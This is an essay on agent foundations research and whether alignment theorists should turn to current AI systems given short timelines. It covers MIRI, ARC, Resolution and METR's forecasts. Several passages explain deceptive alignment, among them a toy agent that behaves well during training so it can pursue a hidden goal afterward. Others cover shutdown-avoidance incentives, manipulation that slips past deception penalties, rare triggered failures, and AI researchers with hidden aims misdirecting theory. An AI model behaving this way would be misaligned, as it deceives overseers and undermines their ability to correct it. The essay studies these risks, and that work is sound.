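# Turning agent theory toward current AI systems when timelines are short

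## What agent foundations set out to explain

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for a precise, general account of what agents are, how they ought to reason and choose, and what would justify trusting one, whatever it is made of. It developed mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose agent foundations team has since closed. The work began before it had this name. In a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled its agenda to include the phrase, to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue at the same time. Some researchers now argue that advanced AI will arrive before this research can produce useful results, and that theorists should work on the systems companies are already building.

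Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and finding one is part of the work of agent foundations. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, independent researcher Alex Altair roughly defines an agent as something in the world that more or less maximises a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) and has something like a model of the world and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Altair also keeps a list of cases that a proper definition should settle, including a ball rolling down a hill, biological evolution, and a bottle cap.

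"Alignment" has looser and stricter senses. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave as their user intends. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reserve "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. An agent that does harm because its user intends it to would be aligned in the first sense but not the second.

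### The idealised agent

Classical theories of rational choice start from an agent that stands outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this agent as Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only by pressing buttons and observes it only through the pixels on the screen. He can hold the whole game in mind, along with every other game it might be, and never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game.

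The mathematical version is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and drops those that don't fit what it has seen. It weights each remaining program by 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining steps. No computer can run this calculation, and AIXI considers only computable worlds, so it can never appear in one of its own hypotheses.

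Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because its idealisation removes the features they want to understand, not because it is impractical. A program that controls the cooling of the data centre it runs in has these features. Its computing gives off heat, which changes the temperatures it reads, so it affects its environment just by thinking for longer, and there is no clean channel between the two. It can't hold a complete model of the building, because that model would have to include the servers, the program running on them, and the model itself. If the program can also update its own software, its choices now can change how it makes choices later. And because it is made of the same chips it looks after, its own parts can fail or work against it.

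Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm found a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

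### Four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, which they say are all parts of a single problem.

Decision theory studies what it means to choose well. The standard method is to work out what each available action would lead to and then take the best one. But an agent inside the world will take only one of those actions, and if it knows its own code, it may be able to work out which. The theory then needs a way to determine what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

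The question becomes a practical problem when one tries to program an answer. Demski and Garrabrant give an agent the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose the agent proved that the five brings $5 and the ten brings $0. It would then take the five, which does bring $5. The claim about the ten would also be true, because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the whole statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove that it would. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes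 the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged this example slightly by making the ten the default. In a world this simple, an agent that checks short proofs first gets the ten. The problem returns when the world is harder to predict, because the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious one barely does. The example shows that the standard theory doesn't explain the "what if" it relies on, though nobody expects a real machine to fail at choosing between banknotes. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same gap through a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Both will make the same choice, though neither can affect the other. What if the copy runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time?

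The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent should form beliefs when the true world is too big to be among its hypotheses. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning, starts with a set of possible worlds and shifts weight away from those that fit the evidence badly. Many of its guarantees assume that the set includes the true world. If it doesn't, the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

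A related gap is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box containing a very complicated contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle doubt about which contraption is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knew the contraption would also know which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner could have the full blueprint and still have to guess. Most reasoning about the consequences of a plan involves this kind of uncertainty.

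Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can trust a more capable successor that it builds or grows into. People who build advanced AI are in the position of the weaker agent. The agent cannot predict all of the successor's moves, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Nor can the agent rely on the argument that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, because a formal system that can prove its own soundness is inconsistent.

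Agent foundations also set out to explain corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off, but almost any goal gives a system some reason to prevent this, since it achieves nothing while off. Researchers often study a toy version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which a machine shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that penalties for deception would work, because a capable system would then have reason to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

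Subsystem alignment concerns the agent's own parts. Someone who solves a problem by searching a huge space of candidate programs could end up with a program that pursues an aim of its own, and the question is how to prevent this. Machine learning is a search of this sort, so the question is less remote than the one about banknotes.

### Trained systems and deceptive alignment

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Text, images or sensor readings enter as numbers, pass through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by the weights, and come out as a prediction or an action. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. To train the network, engineers choose a loss function, which measures how far the output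 falls short of what they want, and run gradient descent. This procedure uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. Deployment is the period of actual use, when the inputs may differ from those used in training. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and they cannot tell what the network will do by looking at them.

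*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows if gradient descent produces a network that itself searches for good plans. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it runs such a search internally, guided by an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. The objective inside a trained network is whichever one happened to go with good scores in training, which need not be the one the engineers intended. Suppose they reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red clutter, the system may head competently for the clutter.

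Deceptive alignment is a worse case, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. The engineers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B during training, gradient descent changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its objective stays the same and it can go to B in the remaining three. The agent therefore does best by its own objective if it looks aligned until training ends.

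The agent in this example knows all the rules of the set-up, which is a strong assumption. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the model must have some understanding of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. They distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and in 2019 they described deceptive alignment as a hypothesis.

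### Why testing would not do

If deceptive alignment can occur, good test results are much weaker evidence that a model is aligned, because a deceptively aligned model passes the tests too. Soares and Fallenstein had already objected to relying on tests plus a gut feeling that the system would keep working outside them. They wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this system should solve it.

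Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the point with a deliberately simple problem. You want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You cannot understand the code, so you can only watch its output. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest such delay is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so no feasible amount of watching rules out a late failure. Averaging over all programs of that length hardly helps, and neither does favoring fast programs.

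This result concerns the worst case over arbitrary programs, and a network trained by gradient descent is not an arbitrary program. The argument also depends on the code being unreadable. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code. Their result is therefore a strong argument against relying on testing alone, but a much weaker one against combining testing with some knowledge of what training tends to produce or what the weights compute.

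### What the programme hoped to deliver

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) calls the aim of agent foundations "deconfusion", roughly the ability to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense by accident. Few researchers in the field expected it to produce a blueprint. The paper gives the example that in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation, whereas a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. MIRI wanted similar clarity about words like "optimisation" and "aiming", and wanted it early, because people can build a powerful system by gradient descent without clear concepts. Evolution produced human minds without any model of the process, and those minds invented birth control, which works against the reproduction that evolution selected for.

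Soares and Fallenstein draw their analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works back through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands the ideal player knows what a practical program should approximate.

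Other defenders of the programme differed in how much they hoped it would achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, identified four cases for it. Two are modest: the work yields useful results along the way, and it helps with deconfusion. The other two call for a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up, or exact enough to predict any agent, including one produced by opaque machine learning. The difference between these last two matters a good deal if time is short, because a method for building one aligned agent helps only if developers use it, and those who already have a working method may not.

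The method was nearly all mathematics and argument. In a later essay, *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that experiments on existing models would not help, because those models do not yet show the phenomenon being studied. A commenter replied that humans and current models are both agents to some degree, so a theory that explains nothing about either has given people little reason to rely on it for stronger agents.

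Altair expects even incremental results from this kind of work to take years. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein felt they had to explain why anyone should begin when smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. Four years later, MIRI reported that many of its staff were alarmed at how fast machine learning was advancing. "Short timelines" is the view that AI surpassing humans at nearly all cognitive work may arrive within a few years. Near-term theory, which some writers call "prosaic", is mathematical or conceptual work on AI systems that developers build with known machine-learning methods, and its results are meant for use within a few years. Near-term theorists try to explain trained networks and can accept an answer that holds only for networks.

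## What counts as near-term theory and who has turned to it

Almost any alignment theorist could claim to be doing near-term theory. Three tests make the definition stricter:

- The work has to concern systems that developers train by known methods.
- Someone has to be able to check it on an existing model or on a stated protocol, meaning a precise written procedure for training or overseeing a model.
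- A partial result has to be usable. If researchers get only halfway before time runs out, developers or evaluators should be able to do something with that half.

Most agent foundations work fails these tests. A theory of agents "whatever they are made of" isn't about trained networks in particular, and Altair doubts that experiments on existing models would help. Whether partial results are useful is less clear. One such result is logical induction, MIRI's theory of how a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) counted it among MIRI's successes and described it as a hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics could work, which matters because real AI systems might reason that way too. Another theorist can build on a hint like that, but it is little help to a developer deciding whether to release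 a model.

Purely empirical alignment work passes all three tests, usually more easily than theory does. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a study from Anthropic, examines whether AI agents can carry out extra training that reduces deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure many of them. Anyone can check such a result, and even a partial improvement is useful. But a better score doesn't explain why the model should behave well in situations the benchmark leaves out. Work counts as theory when it explains this, either with a proof or with a tested account of what training does to a network.

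Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory and related experiments, makes a similar distinction. It wants "principled reasons" for expecting good behaviour in controlled settings to carry over to settings that are hard to control. It describes most AI companies' approaches as reactive, because they work but give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution competes with those companies for researchers, so it has some incentive to sharpen the contrast. It expects its proofs to rest on simplified models of AI systems, so even a formal proof would still need empirical tests.

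### Hard cases

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights. For a simple kind of network with random weights, the algorithm needs less computation than running the network on many random inputs. Nobody deploys networks with random weights, since they do nothing useful, so it is unclear whether a result about them counts as near-term theory.

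Read literally, ARC's result on random networks fails the requirement about trained systems, because nobody has trained these networks. But gradient descent starts from random weights, and training changes their values without changing the layers or the arithmetic. ARC also wants to use the estimate as a baseline. It is right for nearly all random networks, so if a trained network departs from it by a wide margin, some structure in the weights should explain why. The result is easy to check by generating a random network, running the algorithm, and comparing its answer with the network's average output over a very large number of inputs. ARC has turned this into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants try to improve on its algorithms.

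Nobody could use ARC's result about random networks by itself to judge a real model. In a 2026 account of the agenda, one of ARC's researchers admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe structure and feed it into an estimate. The result therefore counts as a step in a near-term programme, but would not qualify as near-term theory on its own. ARC's experiments on small language models with one to four layers fit the definition better. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, presented them as work on failures too rare for random testing to find, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

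The second test mentions protocols, so it also covers work that involves no particular model. Some theorists study debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge, and try to prove that enough training makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Resolution plans to assume certain things about training and prove the rest, without trying to prove the claim for neural networks themselves. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line, and developers can move their practice closer to the protocol even if the assumptions hold only roughly.

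The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, is harder to classify. RESI wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms whose guarantees would still be meaningful for superintelligent systems, which it distinguishes from work on safeguards for existing models. A guarantee for some future architecture would fail the test about known training methods. However, RESI also plans working demonstrations in real systems, and it wants to map what is impossible under stated assumptions. A proof that no method can achieve some safety goal would immediately help anyone about to try it. RESI's main aim is therefore not near-term theory, though some of its results may qualify.

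### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI changed course twice, but neither change was a move from agent foundations into near-term theory prompted by short timelines, though MIRI is where one would most expect to find such a move.

In 2017 MIRI began a second, engineering-heavy line of research alongside agent foundations. Staff built software to test their intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Part of the appeal, Soares explained, was that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research, whereas MIRI had previously known how to do that only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

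But one of the main goals was to find an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI expected any advanced system built on principles like today's to be too opaque to align, and wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. Although the research involved writing software, much of it was about systems that nobody yet knew how to build. Soares conceded that the new algorithms wouldn't be able to tell cat pictures from other pictures any time soon.

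Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave it up partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive. This is a version of the argument from short timelines, but here it was a reason to drop an engineering project, and it didn't lead MIRI to work on existing models. Its leaders were just as pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and thought MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble the popular ones.

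MIRI did do some near-term theory. In 2020 its researcher Evan Hubinger published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with methods close to existing ones. He also used complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, to analyse alignment proposals. MIRI listed this among its public work that year, but its leaders had put their main hopes elsewhere.

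MIRI began to scale back alignment research in late 2020. In 2023 it started moving into public awareness and governance, and in 2024 it announced a strategy centred on them. Its June 2024 newsletter reported that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of that month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding before deciding to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process and then on grant and job applications. The team planned to continue its work independently.

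MIRI's reasons applied to more than agent foundations. In an update at the end of 2024, it wrote that technical alignment research, both its own and the rest of the field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. That judgement covers near-term theory too. MIRI agreed that time was short, but concluded that governments needed to gain more time by acting together to suspend frontier AI research. It now believed an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless they did.

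### ARC's narrower goal

ARC's recent change of direction took place within near-term theory, since ARC was already working on neural networks. The change brought its research closer to something people could check.

One of ARC's earlier research problems was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows but doesn't show in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage and is supposed to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might correctly predict that the footage will look fine, even though in some sense it knows the footage is false. The visitor who wrote the essay found the problem sensible as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

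In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around beating random sampling. Sampling means running a network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results, which takes a very long time if the behaviour of interest is rare. ARC wants to do better by using the network's internal structure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022 credits the new goal with most of the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress he has seen there. An insider's impression of progress is weak evidence. A stronger reason to favour the goal is that sampling provides a benchmark, so outsiders can check whether an algorithm beats it.

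ARC has narrowed the problem its researchers work on day to day, but its long-term ambition remains large. It hopes eventually to record the structure that forms in a powerful model as it trains, use that structure to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Christiano took charge of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. ARC's staff page lists him as one of five full-time researchers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices.

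### Timaeus and Resolution

Resolution, the largest new commitment to near-term theory, grew out of two existing groups. One of them was Timaeus, a research organisation that applied singular learning theory to alignment. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Timaeus also worked on developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by following the stages in which it forms during training. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

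The other group was the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. That team had run the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. The fund covers topics including complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and its grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million to a total of more than £27 million.

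The founders launched their organisation as Sequent but renamed it Resolution two weeks later because, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a friend's formal verification company had taken the name about a month before them. Resolution then announced a grant of $108 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. MIRI, by comparison, never spent more than $7.7 million in a year between 2019 and 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. It aims to have 40 to 80 within two years.

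The size follows from the timeline, since Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed. Resolution notes that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet affected how companies train frontier models, and doubts that small groups could do so in such a short time. It also plans to hand much of the research to AI systems, and sees theory as a good way to check their output, since a proof screens out false progress that an experiment might miss. The founders want to pursue many approaches at once because they don't think any one of them is highly likely to succeed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the plan in *Import AI 461*. He thinks people can manage the surprising failures of today's systems by monitoring them, but that AI which builds its own successors will need better alignment techniques.

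Agent foundations has a modest place in these plans. Resolution lists it under game theory, next to mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested players to a desired outcome. It expects that some deep ideas from agendas with distant goals, such as agent foundations and ARC's heuristic arguments, can be applied "more prosaically" to existing language models, perhaps in combination with debate or other training methods. The three tests put most of ARC's programme on the near-term side because outsiders can already check its intermediate results, while Resolution classifies it by how far away its final goal is.

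Resolution doesn't specify which ideas from agent foundations it would use. Its closest example comes from game theory more broadly. A debate between AIs may have a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing its strategy, but this doesn't help if training never reaches it in practice. Theorists could try to work out which equilibria particular training methods reach, and an answer would be useful even without a general theory of agents.

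In August 2026 Irving debated Yudkowsky at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

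## The argument from short timelines, premise by premise

The case for leaving agent foundations rests on four premises:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive work, is probably a few years away.
2. Foundational theory needs longer than that.
3. Unfinished theory is worth little.
4. Theorists can do useful work on current systems instead.

The conclusion needs all four premises. A theorist who expects to run out of time can still reasonably continue if a partial theory is useful, or if nothing else they could do would help more. The two premises about time are also in tension, because AI that is close to surpassing humans may be able to do much of the theory, which would then take less time.

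### How close transformative AI is

Much of the evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, it would reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a working year by late 2028.

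Reanalyses support the trend more than the exact figures. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known, although the estimate often rests on a few attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in early models could greatly lengthen their horizons. Current models are well past that range.

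A more serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons grow tenfold a year, gaps of that size amount to a delay of about a year and a half, which would barely weaken the argument. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay could be far longer.

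AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little evidence to check the estimate against.

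The estimate has shifted forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, the earliest forecast among them gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change, so their forecast rests largely on METR's evidence and adds little independent support.

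Forecasters who answered a broader question gave much later dates. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The claim that transformative AI is probably a few years away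 is inconsistent with these forecasts.

The panel's dates may be too late. It answered before most of this year's results in mathematics, and AI had nearly reached one of its short-range forecasts before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours for the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found superforecasters much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecast about every non-physical occupation resembles those economic forecasts at least as much as it resembles a benchmark forecast, so the errors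 on benchmarks don't justify moving 2050 all the way to 2028.

The panel's milestone, AI beating good professionals at everything, may also be the wrong deadline for a theorist. AI could be doing most AI research years earlier, and developers could then quickly build systems very different from any that people have studied. The evidence from METR bears most directly on when AI will do most AI research. A few years is a reasonable guess for that, but the panel's milestone will probably take longer.

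### Whether the foundations still need so long

Estimates of how long agent foundations research would take are informal and assume that humans do the work. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends such research even when human effort could not make it practical for decades.

That assumption about who does the work looks much weaker after 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

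The work is also cheap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given to a model. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000. Only a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the method can do more than find exceptions.

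So if foundational theory were mainly proving theorems that somebody had already stated, 15 years of it might now fit into a few months. But much of the work in agent foundations is finding formal statements worth proving. The problems AI solved were already stated precisely. The Riemann hypothesis is too, so anyone can ask a model to prove it. Agent foundations has few such statements, and there is no agreed formal version of questions like "What would have happened if the agent had done something else?" or "Is this thing an agent?"

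Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill shows why this is hard to automate. The agent takes the five, but its proof is correct and nothing inside the formal system marks the result as a mistake. Researchers learned that the agent's rule for "what if" was a bad one because they could see that turning down ten dollars for five is absurd.

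Fast proving would still help a good deal. Someone with a new definition of an agent could have a model work out its consequences and apply it to Altair's list of cases, including the ball on the hill and the bottle cap. A definition that once took a year to refute might take an afternoon. People would still have to think of definitions worth testing and judge whether an odd consequence refutes a definition or is something new they have learned about agents.

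A milder form of the difficulty appears in ordinary mathematics. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can verify that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the problem mathematicians originally posed. Leech and colleagues noted that, days after the release, no one had yet confirmed that the two matched. This comparison is merely tedious for a well-known conjecture, but it can't be made for "agent", which has no original statement.

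Current models are weakest at roughly this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Reinforcement learning may explain the gap. It trains a model by rewarding success, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to confirm.

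The gap may not last. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Whether foundational theory still needs more time than is available depends on how much of the work is proving results and how much is choosing what to prove, which nobody has measured.

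### What half a theory is worth

Nesov accepts that time may be short but argues that unfinished theory would still be valuable. If AI takes over alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and how well they can do that depends on how well they already understand the line of research. People can still put a hopelessly incomplete agenda into a prompt, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Partial progress on agent foundations is therefore valuable even to someone who gives long timelines no weight. Nesov contrasts it with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), which may produce useful results soon anyway.

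A commenter on the essay replied that short timelines probably still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. Giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing, but the time spent writing it could have gone to safety work on existing systems or to governance. The half-paper might also steer research in the wrong direction and entrench a bad idea. And researchers who have spent years on long-term theory have a motive to find the essay's argument convincing.

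The commenter doesn't derive the factor of ten, so it is best read as a guess. The worry about motives applies equally to people who have moved to working on current systems. The possibility of entrenching a mistake is more troubling because, on Nesov's account, the seed is valuable only because later researchers will follow it.

Other commenters asked whether anyone would set AI systems to work on agent foundations. One thought that the leaders of AI companies would decide, since they control most of the computing power, and that theorists should therefore concentrate on making their agendas credible to those leaders. Another replied that theorists can use the companies' models themselves, since the companies sell access to nearly their best ones. A third warned that the companies might stop selling access once the models became too dangerous or too valuable to share. That warning now has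 some support, since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with models that outsiders could not use.

An AI doing the research could also have aims of its own and develop a half-finished theory in a misleading direction. The less people understand the theory, the less likely they are to notice. One commenter concluded that if AI assistance is close, the most important things to produce now are ways to verify an approach, so that people can hand the approach to AIs, and information about whether it could ever work.

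This makes some kinds of unfinished theory worth much more than others. A half-finished proof has lost most of its value, because a model can probably finish it or find another. Clearly stated problems keep their value, as do lists of cases that any answer must get right and known reasons why an attractive definition fails. Agent foundations has produced a fair number of these. The claim that unfinished theory is worth little is therefore too strong, though it may well be true of the specific work a theorist would do over the next two years.

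### Whether theorists have something better to do

Independent researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have considered shifting away from foundational work and mostly decided against it. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) aim to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, then use the result to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts and direct the AI towards it. If timelines are short, they expect to hand some of the work to AI. But they think human understanding will remain the main bottleneck, because somebody has to distinguish "slop from actual progress", so they plan to stay with foundations "until very late in the game".

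Their central idea is natural abstraction, the hypothesis that some ways of summarising the world suit the world itself, whoever is looking. Their standard example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so what an observer knew about individual molecules soon stops helping to predict the gas. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, even to a superintelligence. If many concepts summarise the world the way temperature summarises a gas, people and AI systems may share them, which would give people a way to read an AI's thinking.

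Wentworth and Lorell argue that engineering usually works well where people already understand the theory, and that without that understanding, trial and error has too many possibilities to search through. Modern AI is a counterexample, since developers built very capable systems without a settled theory of why training works. The claim is more convincing for safety, where even one undetected failure may be too many. Their argument about slop fits METR's findings on judgement rather well. But it doesn't establish that agent foundations is the understanding people will need. Someone checking an AI's proposed alignment method for a language model might learn more from studying language models than from studying agent foundations.

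Wentworth and Lorell's own programme also spans both kinds of theory. One half starts from physical systems such as the gas. The other half is close to near-term theory. It would involve training networks of several designs on real-world data and looking for patterns that they all represent in the same way, probably using singular learning theory. Wentworth and Lorell call it wide open and don't yet know what the next solid result will look like, which is some evidence that foundational work is slow.

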